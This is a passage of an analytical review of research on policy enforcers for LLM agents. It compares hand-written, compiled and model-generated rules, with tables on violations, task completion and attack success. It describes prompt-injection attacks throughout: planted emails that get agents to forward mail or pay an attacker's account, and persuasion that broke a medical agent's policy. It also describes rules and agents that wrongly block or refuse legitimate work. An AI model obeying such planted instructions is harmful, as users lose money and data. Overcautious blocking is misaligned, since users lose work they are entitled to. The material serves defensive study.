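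In the driving test, o1 had the text of the traffic laws but no examples. Its rules gave the wrong behaviour at traffic lights in two scenarios. In a third, its rule should have limited the car to 30 km/h in fog or rain but applied the limit only in the fast lane. Some of its rules passed the test but still made the car drive poorly. The hand-written rule against collisions acts when the vehicle in front comes within ten metres and adjusts the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. o1's rule stopped the car abruptly for any obstacle within five metres. Both count as passes because the test records only whether the car broke a law, not how its braking affects passengers or the driver behind.

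Eight scenarios are also too few to support a firm conclusion. If the two rule sets were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same set by chance one time in four. People may not have written all the "manual" driving rules, because Wang and colleagues took them from FixDrive, an earlier system that members of the same team had built to repair driving behaviour automatically.

### What 23 hand-coded medical rules achieved

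Hong and colleagues then measured how hand-coded rules affect an agent's work. They ran each agent with the full policy in its instructions, first without an enforcer and then with one.

| Test and model | Runs with a violation, no enforcer | Tasks completed, no enforcer | Tasks completed, enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
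| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the enforcer, the violation rate is zero in every row by definition, since a violation here is an action that the rules would have blocked. The column for completed tasks is more informative, because rules that blocked much legitimate work would have lowered it. The gains for the car assistant and medical records are statistically significant, while the airline gains could be chance. The medical gain also depends on the baseline. An agent that built its own web requests, as in the original benchmark, completed 64% of tasks, and the rise from there to 67% isn't significant.

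Hong and colleagues also had a model write requests to persuade the medical agent to break the policy. On a sample of 50 requests, the agent broke it in 62% of runs, even though the policy was in its instructions. A rule that exists only in a prompt therefore gives weak protection against a determined user.

### Why coverage is not reliability

Hong and colleagues coded rules for 23 of the medical policy's 88 requirements. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), all at the company Sondera, set out to cover more of the policy automatically. Gemini 3 Pro reads the policy and the list of tools and writes rules in Cedar, an open-source access-control language from Amazon. A program then checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never take effect, and a second model judges whether the rules match the policy's meaning.

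To test the rules, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the medical agent and counted how many their rules would have blocked. The runs came from all three of Hong and colleagues' set-ups, on tasks that contain no attempt to provoke a violation. A write is a call that adds something to a patient's record, such as a prescription. The last column is calculated from the paper's totals.

| Set-up | Runs blocked, of 300 | Runs with a write | Of these, blocked | Blocked runs without a write |
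|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent builds its own web requests | 91 | 89 | 89 | 2 |
| Agent has eight ready-made tools | 173 | 84 | 79 | 94 |
| Eight tools and the 23 hand-coded rules | 167 | 86 | 85 | 82 |

Mondl and colleagues treat the high block rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. Their rules do cover requirements that the hand-coded ones omit. But a single rule forbidding every write would have blocked every run with a write (89 of 89, 84 of 84 and 86 of 86) and scored slightly better. A block rate can measure reliability only if someone checks which blocks were correct, which Mondl and colleagues did not do. They also did not measure how many tasks an agent could still finish under their rules.

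Some of the blocks were surely correct under the policy as written, which requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before each write. The two rules for this fired 416 times each, more than any others. It is less clear whether a doctor should have to confirm every blood-pressure reading, since models drafted the policy and no hospital ever decided on that requirement.

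Other rules seem only to obstruct the agent. One, which fired 346 times, forbids any further tool call after a tool returns an error. The policy requires the agent to stop, report the failure and suggest safe next steps, which is sensible if the database is down but not if the agent has mistyped a date. The rule would also prevent the retries that Hong and colleagues credit for the good completion rates under their own rules. Another rule, which fired 139 times, forbids searches for more than 50 records at once. The policy only limits the agent to retrieving what it needs, so the person or system that wrote the rule chose the number.

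These two rules also apply to calls that only read data, which may explain the last column of the table. With the eight tools, the rules blocked 94 of the 216 runs without a write (44%), judging by the totals Mondl and colleagues report, although they state that their rules cannot block such runs.

Two rules about urgency, each from a reasonable source, combine badly. One forbids an order for a service, such as a test, if its stated priority is anything other than "stat", the medical term for immediately. The other forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. If the user hasn't, an order marked "routine" breaks the first rule, and changing it to "stat" breaks the second. An order with no stated priority satisfies both, so the rules don't strictly contradict each other, and a program that looks for contradictions can pass them.

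The first of the two rules came from the hand-written code, not from the policy. To make the comparison with Hong and colleagues fair, Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 translate extra restrictions from that code into Cedar. Of the 29 blocking rules that fired at least once, 14 came from this translation, so the generated rule set is partly a copy of the hand-written one. Mondl and colleagues warn that rules which are too narrow lead developers to switch protection off. Since this set blocks almost every write, that seems the most likely outcome here.

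### Violations and unfinished work in customer service

Yu and colleagues, at the company Corners, provide a better test, because people wrote both the policies and the separate rules used to judge the outcome. They used an open model with 26 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own machines, to compile the airline and shop policies of τ²-bench into 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. The same model then ran the agent. They counted violations with 16 hand-written rules for the airline and 11 for the shop, because using the compiled rules to evaluate themselves would be circular.

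| | Violations among writes, no enforcer | Violations among writes, compiled rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Airline, if one "yes" covers several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Shop | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Shop, if one "yes" covers several changes | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The policies require the customer's confirmation before a change. It is unclear whether a customer who agrees to a list of changes has confirmed them all, though the person who wrote the policy could quickly clarify this. The reduction is large under either interpretation, but the size of the original problem depends on which one is used.

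Yu and colleagues checked the hand-written rules they used to measure violations by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of writes. It disagreed with the rules in 77 of 159 cases. In 30 of these, the model made a factual error, such as treating a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 depended on how the confirmation clause was interpreted, and one remained unresolved. The other three came from errors in the hand-written rules for the shop, which had allowed a refund to the wrong card and two exchanges of an item for itself. Yu and colleagues added two rules to catch these errors, and the shop's measured violation rate under the compiled rules rose from 3.3% to the 6.9% in the table.

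The machine-compiled rules lacked the same two policy clauses as the human-written rules, and these omissions account for 21 of the shop's 40 remaining violations. This is one example from one team, but people and models have rarely been directly observed making the same errors in safety rules. The team would not have found the omissions by comparing the two rule sets.

An enforcer can also lower violations by keeping the agent from doing its job. The shop agent made almost as many writes as before, so inactivity does not explain its drop in violations. Its success rate went from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that could be chance. The airline agent made only a third as many writes as before, but it completed 47.6% of tasks, up from 39.2%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain from −1.2 to +18.0 percentage points. Its consistency improved more clearly, with the estimated chance of passing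 the same task three times in a row rising from 23% to 37%.

The airline test favors cautious agents, however. When Yu and colleagues repeated it with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, while the agent made only 28 writes in 250 runs. About 117 runs passed, so at least 89 passed without the agent changing anything. In many of these tasks, the correct response is evidently to refuse the customer's request. An agent whose rules made it refuse nearly everything would do well on those tasks but badly at a real airline, where most callers presumably have legitimate requests.

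### Why "not significantly worse" does not mean "as good"

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent under three rule sets in turn: the rules from their small model, the hand-written reference rules, and rules that a frontier model had compiled. They report that task success with the small model's rules was not significantly worse than with either alternative. The only significant difference was that the agent succeeded more often on a single try with the small model's rules than with the hand-written ones. They add that these results do not show that the rule sets are equivalent.

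That caution is necessary because a small experiment can easily fail to find a difference that exists. Let d be the success rate under the compiled rules minus the rate under the hand-written rules. The compiled rules are "significantly worse" only if the whole confidence interval for d lies below zero. A claim that they are equally good has to meet a stricter condition:

```
not significantly worse:   upper limit of d ≥ 0
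equally good, within δ:    −δ < lower limit of d  and  upper limit of d < δ
```

The margin δ is the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and experimenters have to choose it before the experiment. In the airline experiment, with 50 tasks and five tries at each, the interval for the effect of the enforcer was about 19 points wide. If a comparison of two rule sets were equally noisy and the measured difference were exactly zero, the interval would run from about −9.6 to +9.6 points, so the agent could still fail nearly one more task in ten with the compiled rules. An airline that cared about differences of three points would need around ten times as many tasks, because the width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

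A larger experiment of this kind would still not compare the rules on safety. Violations are measured against the hand-written rules, which would score zero by definition, so Yu and colleagues compare the hand-written and compiled rules on task success alone. They did check refusals in one direction by replaying the runs without an enforcer. The hand-written rules also forbade all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules would have refused, and 153 of 159 in the shop. The compiled rules therefore block little that the hand-written ones would allow, but the check doesn't measure what both sets miss or wrongly forbid.

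### What a conformance of 100% measures

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports the strongest results. Its system, Agent-C, checks each tool call while the model is generating it and steers the model towards a call that the rules allow. On airline and shop tasks, conformance to the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and the share of tasks completed rose by about four points for each. Open models averaged 82.27% conformance under AgentSpec, the system by Wang and colleagues, and 100% under Agent-C. This last comparison is between both the enforcers and their rule languages. For instance, a rule in Agent-C can use the shop's database to check who owns an order, which a rule in AgentSpec cannot.

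Conformance of 100% means only that no action broke the formal rules, and two of the paper's own examples suggest that these don't always express the policy. The shop's policy sends refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Agent-C's developers encode it as follows, where `||` means "or":

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true ||
contains(payment, "gift_card")
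```

They call this a faithful translation, but the second condition only checks that the payment method's name contains "gift_card", not whose card it is. Unless the refund tool has its own safeguard, an agent could follow the rule and still send a refund to a stranger's gift card. The paper's example of an authentication rule is instead too strict. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and postcode, but the rule accepts only the email lookup. A customer who has forgotten which address they used would be locked out.

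The conformance figure does not support the paper's claim that frontier models can write such rules from a policy. An agent forced to follow generated rules would also reach 100%, no matter how badly the model had misread the policy.

### Who wrote the rules, and from what

In these experiments, researchers again wrote the rules in place of domain experts, and the material they worked from varied considerably.

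| Study | Source of the hand-written rules | What the authors worked from | Errors that the study did not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The researchers, and an earlier system for driving | Descriptions of the risks in the test data | Wrongful blocks by o1's rules for code |
| Hong and colleagues | The researchers | Two benchmark policies and one drafted by models | Violations of requirements without a formal rule |
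| Mondl and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | The policy drafted by models | Misses and wrongful blocks |
| Yu and colleagues | The researchers | The benchmark's policy | Violations when the hand-written rules are in force |
| *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* | The researchers | The benchmark's policy | Mistakes in the rules themselves |

Wang and colleagues used only a tenth of the cases to develop rules, to limit the advantage of knowing the test's hazards in advance, but the remaining cases came from the same categories of risk. A fairer trial would give practitioners and a model the same policy, hide the test from both, and have other practitioners judge every blocked or permitted action.

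The lack of a domain expert left the most visible gap in the medical rules. Hong and colleagues judged 34 of the medical requirements enforceable and coded 23. The benchmark already enforced one more. The other ten needed medical knowledge that they thought an expert could list, such as the proper dosage units for different drugs, but they had no expert. The generated Cedar rules did not fill this gap. They require a prescription to state a timing, a route and a dose, but none of them checks whether the dose is in the right unit for the drug.

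## Experiments with rules generated anew for each request

Nobody can list in advance every legitimate reason for a personal assistant with access to a bank account, a mailbox and the web to send money. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, consider two requests to the same assistant: "refund the person who sent me money last week" and "summarize my inbox". A call to `send_money` completes the first task, but during the second it is theft. A fixed rule has to treat both calls alike. Allowing payments would let a planted instruction empty the account while the agent summarises the mail, but forbidding them would stop the user from making refunds.

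A fixed rule could also have the agent ask the user before each payment. That may work for payments, but a general assistant can have hundreds of tools, and Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that frequent confirmations tire users, who then grant too many permissions. Ideally, they would have a personal security expert write a policy for every request. Since nobody can supply one, they propose a language model as the next best option. For this kind of agent, the realistic alternative to a generated rule is therefore a cruder rule that someone wrote in advance.

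### Why the generator should not read the mail

When a language model generates the policy that restrains an agent, planted text that fools the agent could fool the generator too, and the enforcer would not stop an attacker who controls the policy. The usual solution is to restrict what the generator reads. In Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, the generator receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation. It writes the policy before the agent has read anything from outside, so an attacker who can only send emails or edit web pages cannot influence the policy.

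Tiffany and colleagues add that turning one request into a policy is a short, well-defined task, whereas an agent can drift from its goal at any of dozens of steps. This argument is weaker because it gives a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but the generator can still misread an honest request, possibly in the same way as the agent.

A drawback of isolation is that the generator doesn't know what is in the mailbox or the bank records. Tsai and Bagdasarian let developers mark some information as trusted and show it to the generator. In the prototype of their system, Conseca, this includes the date, the users' names and email addresses, and the names of all files and directories. If it knows the addresses, the generator can restrict outgoing mail to one team instead of the whole company. But, as they point out, an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction. A file name can also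 contain one, so if the agent saves an attachment under the name its sender chose, that name might carry a stranger's text to the generator.

### Conseca against two fixed policies

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks on a Linux machine with ten simulated users. The tasks involved files and email, such as backing up important files by email, and all required some judgement. The agent used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and ran five times under each policy.

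| Policy | Average tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Generated for each request | 12.0 | Yes |

The zero is uninformative because every task required the agent to write something. The comparison with the permissive policy is more useful. The agent completed almost as many tasks under the generated policies as under the permissive one, and only the generated policies stopped the forwarding without stopping all work.

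In the forwarding test, an employee emailed to ask that all mail about urgent security vulnerabilities be forwarded immediately to `employee@work.com`. Without a policy, the agent forwarded mail even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox into categories. The generated policies denied forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably asked for it. An expert's fixed rule against sending mail outside the company would not have prevented the forwarding, because the address was internal. The test used only one planted message, and Tsai and Bagdasarian describe their results as preliminary.

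One constraint in their generated policy for answering urgent work email doesn't match its stated reason. According to the reason, the recipient must be on the list of work addresses, but the constraint only checks that the address contains `@work.com`. It therefore allows email to people who aren't on the list, and even to an address ending in `@work.com.example.net`, which belongs to a different domain. A user who approved the reason would have approved a stricter rule than the one the enforcer applied.

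### Generated policies and human knowledge in Progent

Shi and colleagues provide more evidence on what people add. In their system, Progent, each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. A payment rule could look like this:

```
allow send_money when { recipient == "Apple's account" and amount <= 100 }
fallback return "Payment not allowed" priority 1
```

The fallback specifies whether the enforcer responds to a blocked call by returning a message to the agent (as here), asking the user, or ending the run. The enforcer checks a tool's rules in order of priority, with prohibitions first when priorities are equal, and blocks any call that no rule allows. If the rules omit a tool by mistake, the enforcer therefore blocks legitimate calls to it instead of letting harmful ones through.

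Shi and colleagues expect people to write the generic rules, such as a ban on deleting a hospital's database, and a model to write the rules for each request. The model can also revise its rules when a tool returns new information. This weakens the isolation, because the new information may include planted text. In the first version of Progent, targeting the revisions raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 2.2% to 4.0%. The current version uses a solver, a program that decides questions of logic, to check whether a revision narrows or widens what the agent may do. Revisions that narrow it take effect at once, while those that widen it, only 6% of the total, need approval.

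The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the results of tool calls. It has four assistants, for banking, Slack, travel and office work. Shi and colleagues also used ASB, in which the attacker can add a malicious tool to the agent's collection.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no enforcer | Generated policies | With human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | 0%, after a person reviewed the generated policies |
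| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | 0%, with policies that people wrote |

No generic rules backed up the generated policies, and on AgentDojo the system automatically approved every widening of a policy, to imitate a careless user. The low rates are therefore good evidence that models can write useful policies for such requests. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rate stayed below 5% whichever model wrote the policies.

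Sources differ on how the 0% on AgentDojo was achieved. Yu and colleagues attribute it to hand-written policies, citing the second version of Shi and colleagues' paper. In the current version, Shi and colleagues report 0% when a person reviewed the model's first policy and each proposal to widen it, and removed inappropriate rules. This supports having people correct a model's draft, which takes much less work than writing a policy for every request. The hand-written result is also hard to check, because Yu and colleagues found no hand-written policy files in Progent's public code.

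ASB does compare human-written and generated policies. Most of the generated policies' failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. But whoever installed the tools knows this and can quickly list the trusted ones. The human author's advantage was probably only this knowledge, and a generator given the same list might do about as well.

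### When the request does not name the recipient

Yu and colleagues reran Progent's automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the small open model from their customer-service tests both as the agent and to generate the rules. Progent is a rival to their own system, though they describe their changes to its code and where the comparison is uneven.

| | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | User's tasks completed under attack |
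|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent's generated policies | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |

Generated policies were again far better than none at stopping attacks, but they reduced useful work much more than in the original experiments, where Yu and colleagues reported a loss of about three points. The smaller model may well be part of the reason. With only 16 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the loss is 4.2 to 31.2 points, so the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

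The 5.6% corresponds to 16 successful attacks out of 288, nine of which occurred when the user asked the agent to "pay the bill, like last month". This request requires a payment, so the generator has to allow `send_money`. But the request contains no account number and the generator is not given the bank records, so it has no value for the condition on the recipient. If it leaves the recipient open, the agent can do its job, but planted text can then supply the attacker's account number. A payment to that account satisfies the rule, so the enforcer allows it.

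The other seven successes had the same cause. Three came from a request to pay a bill stored in a file, and four from refunds where the agent had to find the recipient in the transaction history. The original requests did not contain the account number, so no model could have written it into the rules from the request alone. A model could add the recipient after the agent has read the records, but it would have to pick the right account from material that also contains the attacker's. A better model would presumably choose correctly more often.

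A person who knew nothing about this bill could still have written a useful rule in advance. Yu and colleagues' own rules, compiled from a policy document, allow payments only to accounts the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. They refused all 37 attempts to pay the attacker in these tasks, but they also refused the legitimate payment for the bill in the file, because its account number appeared nowhere else. For requests like these, knowing how payments usually work helped the enforcer more than reading the request closely.

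### Rules that refer to what the agent has read

Sapien's solution is a policy that can mention values nobody knows yet. Tiffany and colleagues write a policy as a permitted sequence of tool calls and let it store results for later checks. For the refund request, a simplified policy in their notation could be:

```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
           amount=PREDICATE(amount_received_last_week))
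```

The full stop means "followed by", and `@history` stores the list of transactions. The two predicates are short Python functions that the generator writes along with the sequence. They look up the proposed recipient and amount in the stored list.

Suppose Ana sent the user $400 last Tuesday. If a hijacked agent tries to pay someone first, the enforcer blocks the call because the sequence starts with `list_transactions`. Once the agent has fetched the list, it may send Ana $400. A payment to an account from a planted email fails the first predicate, and a payment of $4,000 fails the second. After one payment the sequence is complete, so the enforcer blocks any further payment.

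An attacker may have written part of the stored list, for example the description of a transaction. This doesn't break the isolation, because the text is only input to a test that the generator has already fixed, but an attacker may still be able to pass that test. As Tiffany and colleagues describe the language, each predicate checks one argument against the results of earlier calls. If a stranger also sent the user $1 last week, the stranger counts as a sender and $400 counts as an amount received, so a hijacked agent could "refund" $400 to the stranger. Part of the problem is that the user assumed only one person had sent money. A stricter predicate could refuse every payment when there are several senders, but the generator would have to include that condition.

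Some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list", specify even less in advance. Sapien's first policy then allows only the call that fetches the list and leaves a gap after it. Once the agent has the list, the generator fills the gap with a policy for the tasks on it. This exposes the generator to outside text, which Tiffany and colleagues defend by arguing that the user has delegated the request to that page. An attacker who can edit the page could simply add a task, without needing to trick any model.

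A policy can use a language model to answer yes-or-no questions that code can't decide, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. If planted text makes the model answer wrongly, this check fails, but the limits on recipients and tools still apply.

### What a hijacked agent could still do

Tests of prompt injection usually plant instructions and count how often the agent carries them out, so the results depend partly on how well the agent's model resists. To remove that influence, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They treated every yes-or-no check by a model as passed, and every gap filled from the attacker's text as allowing anything. For comparison, they had a model generate a plain list of permitted tools for each request.

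| Benchmark | Attacks per model | Ruled out by a tool list | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks in applications such as GitHub and Google Workspace, with more than 600 tools in total. Tiffany and colleagues wrote the attackers' goals themselves, choosing ones that use the same tools as the user's task. In one case, the agent is compiling interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection to a "strong hire". A list of allowed tools can't prevent this, because the agent needs the file-writing tool for the user's task.

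The 5% to 7% of AgentDojo attacks that Sapien leaves open would succeed if the agent cooperated fully. Progent's 1.0% is the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent with its own resistance, so the figures are not comparable. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien leaves open depend on the meaning of text, usually text that the agent writes, and an exact rule can't judge meaning. Another 16% on Toolathlon and 1.8% on AgentDojo remain because of policies that the generator could have made tighter. Some of these policies allowed the agent to write anywhere in a directory when it needed only one file.

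With Sapien's policies, the agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. Isolation caused many of the additional failures. For example, one policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the request, but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". Sapien is also slow on short tasks, mostly because writing the policy takes time. The average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without it.

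### Whether people can leave the policies to the model

Tiffany and colleagues conclude that models can provide strong protection across diverse tasks "without humans writing or auditing policies". They assume that the request comes from the user, that the generator is uncompromised and follows its instructions, that the tools behave as documented, and that no call can bypass the enforcer.

These assumptions can hold even when a request is unclear, as everyday requests often are. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that "handle my inbox" produces a very broad policy, and that the policy for "reply to Bob" allows a reply to either of two Bobs, one of whom may be an attacker. They suggest that a future version could detect such gaps and ask the user. Benchmarks probably understate the problem because a program grades the results, which is possible only when the request has a fairly definite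 right outcome.

The worst-case analysis used the policies that the models actually wrote, including their mistakes, so the assumption about the generator is less of a concern than it may seem. But the analysis could reveal a mistake only if one of the chosen attacks exploited it. Each Toolathlon task had just one or two attacks, so finding the other mistakes would require an audit.

Tool documentation matters because a condition works only if it applies to the right argument. In one AgentDojo policy, the generator misnamed a parameter, which left the real one unrestricted. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a program that compares policies with the documentation would catch this. Such a program would miss errors in the documentation itself, for example if it describes a tool as read-only when the tool also marks messages as read.

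Human experts also wrote some fixed rules and did some auditing in the experiment. Before any model wrote a policy for Toolathlon, the researchers banned a tool that runs arbitrary Python code, because no condition on its arguments could control what the code does. They also required Sapien to put conditions on shell commands. When automatic checks couldn't settle whether a policy allowed an attack, the researchers examined the case by hand. A request doesn't show how much risk the user will accept, so they leave the question of which large transfers need the user's confirmation to a separate policy, which someone also has to write.

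The results support the narrower claim that people don't need to write a new policy for each clear request. Models wrote both sets of policies in the experiment, so it is unknown whether an expert's policies for the same requests would have stopped more attacks or blocked less work.

### Policies prepared for predicted intentions

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, propose a compromise called CSAgent. During development, a model predicts what users might want from each function of an application and writes rules for each intention. For file deletion, it might write one rule that checks the path when the user wants to remove a particular file, and another that checks that a backup exists when the user wants to clear up. When a request arrives, a model identifies the intention and the enforcer applies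 the matching rules.

This gives developers time to read and correct the rules before anyone uses the agent. Each correction benefits every later request with the same intention, so it may be worth having an expert review the rules.

Gong and colleagues also object that policies generated at run time vary too much. They had a model write policies for the same functions several times and scored how similar the results were. Even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible, the average similarity was only 0.76 out of 1. The policies scored 0.91 for similarity of structure but 0.60 for similarity of meaning. Someone who has checked one generated policy therefore can't assume that the next one for the same function will be equivalent. A low score doesn't prove that any of the policies was wrong, though, because two differently written rules can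 block the same calls.

On three benchmarks, including AgentDojo, CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks. It reduced utility by 9.33% and increased delay by 6.83% on average. The attack figure again comes from attempted attacks, so it does not show that CSAgent's policies are tighter than Sapien's.

Writing rules in advance for each type of user intention could help with requests like "pay the bill, like last month". A developer can't know the account number, but can foresee that users will ask to repeat a payment, and can require the recipient to match an earlier one. A model must still recognise the intention at run time. If it mistakes a request to delete one old tax return for a request for a general clear-up, the enforcer will apply the wrong rule, even if an expert has carefully reviewed the rules for both.

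## Experiments with rules learned from labelled cases

Rules learned from labelled cases can draw on knowledge that experts can't state. Decades before language-model agents existed, researchers studying soybean diseases compared such rules with rules that experts had stated.

### Soybean diseases

*Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) tested two sets of rules for diagnosing diseased soybean plants. One set came from plant pathologists, who described how they recognise each disease. The other came from a program that worked out general rules from cases the pathologists had diagnosed. The test covered 15 diseases, with 290 cases for learning and 340 others for testing.

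Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, give results for both rule sets on 340 cases, probably the same ones:

| | Rules from experts' descriptions | Rules learned from diagnosed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
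| Diseases suggested per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The first row is the most relevant to agents, because an enforcer has to allow or block a call and can't offer three alternatives. The learned rules reproduced the pathologists' judgement better than the pathologists' own descriptions did, as one would expect if much of their knowledge was tacit. The rules did not outperform the pathologists themselves, whose diagnoses were the standard of correctness.

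Some of the experts' disadvantage may have come from how the researchers encoded the experts' descriptions. In the expert rules, the researchers gave important signs a weight of 0.8 and confirming signs a weight of 0.2 for every disease. They also experimented with each rule set separately to choose its scoring method and the minimum score for a diagnosis. If they used the 340 test cases for this, the results in both columns are too optimistic.

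The rules or the data also contained errors. Marion Edwards examined both in a note that Bloedorn (1992) forwarded in *Soybean data explanation*. The expert rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, but all ten archived cases had above-normal rainfall, so she reversed the condition. For a leaf disease, the expert rule and the learned rule required opposite conditions, and her two data files also conflicted, so she couldn't tell which rule was wrong. She could not reproduce the published results for the expert rules, but the archived data contained contradictions and apparently differed from the original data.

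The high accuracy of learned rules is less doubtful, since *Large Soybean Database* (1988) reports 97.1% for a different learning method. But rules can fit the cases for reasons an expert would find odd. One branch of the learned rule for purple seed stain requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, and has no condition about purple discoloration. These conditions may distinguish the disease from the others in the data, but they would also match a new disease that damages seeds without shrinking them.

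Later comparisons give mixed results. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, found that learned models can classify more accurately than rules that experts state. Ben-David and Frank (2009), in *Accuracy of machine learning models versus "hand crafted" expert systems*, compared dozens of learned models with an expert system in real use for credit scoring. Most of the models were not significantly more accurate. A few were significantly more accurate at predicting a numerical score, but none were at choosing a category, which Ben-David and Frank consider the more appropriate test. The outcome also depended heavily on the measure of accuracy.

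Combining expert knowledge with machine learning may work better than using either alone. *An Experimental Evaluation of Integrating Machine Learning with Knowledge Acquisition* reports that systems built from both were more accurate and took less time to develop. Ma and colleagues' AutoSpec system applies a similar combination to agents.

### How AutoSpec revises a rule

AutoSpec replays the labelled trajectories under the existing hand-written rules and counts a trajectory as blocked if any rule fires at any step. It then picks out the trajectories where the rules and the labels disagree. Rules need to be broadened where they missed an unsafe trajectory and narrowed where they blocked a safe one.

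The next step uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples. Ma and colleagues give a solver the list of predicates that are true at each step of these trajectories. The solver looks for the simplest combination of predicates that is true in all the misses and in none of the wrongful blocks, and these predicates guide the edits. AutoSpec can add or remove a condition in a rule, add an exception, or add a new rule. It tests the resulting candidates on all the labelled trajectories and keeps the best one if it improves on the current rules. It repeats this process until no candidate helps, the score reaches a target, or it runs out of rounds.

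The score is mainly F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

```
F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 · correct blocks / (2 · correct blocks + wrongful blocks + misses)
```

Take again the rule that blocks every destructive file operation. Suppose people have labelled ten trajectories with harmful deletions, and the rule catches nine. It misses the tenth because the agent used `shutil.rmtree`, a Python function that deletes a whole folder, which the predicate for destructive operations doesn't recognise. The rule also blocks six trajectories in which the agent only cleared away temporary files. AutoSpec might compare these versions:

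| Rule | Unsafe blocked, of 10 | Safe blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block destructive operations | 9 | 6 | 0.72 |
| The same, unless the agent runs a script | 5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The same, unless it is a temporary file | 9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| The temporary-file version, plus a ban on `shutil.rmtree` | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |

The exception for scripts removes every wrongful block but allows four more harmful deletions, so AutoSpec rejects it. AutoSpec keeps the exception for temporary files and adds the ban in the next round.

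In the final rule that Ma and colleagues give for this example, the exception for temporary files is too narrow. It applies only to the first part of the rule, so the ban on `shutil.rmtree` also stops the agent from deleting a temporary folder. The rule still scores 1.00 if no labelled trajectory contains such a deletion. The exception could also be too broad, for example if a temporary file holds the only copy of somebody's unsaved work.

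### Results for code and household robots

The starting rules, which came from AgentSpec, had opposite faults in the two domains. They blocked too much code and too few robot actions.

| Domain and rules | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrongful blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, hand-written | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 31 | 1 |
| Code, revised | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 2 | 0 |
| Robot, hand-written | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
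| Robot, revised | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 4 | 3 |

For the robot, the revised rules are more reliable unless a wrongful block is more than eight times as harmful as a miss. A language model that classified the trajectories made more errors of both kinds, with 9 wrongful blocks and 4 misses. The logic solver contributed much of the improvement. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a simpler ranking of predicates, F1 reached only 0.20 for code and 0.76 for the robot. Revising the code rules took about 20 seconds on a laptop, so the main expense in practice would be labelling the cases.

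The robot's starting figures are surprising. The AgentSpec rules missed 35 of 52 unsafe trajectories, although Wang and colleagues had reported that their hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task. Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they used a different agent and labelled a trajectory unsafe if, for example, the robot carried liquid near electronics or handled a fragile object too roughly. Wang and colleagues had written their rules for the hazards in their own test. The same rules can therefore score very differently depending on who decides what counts as a hazard.

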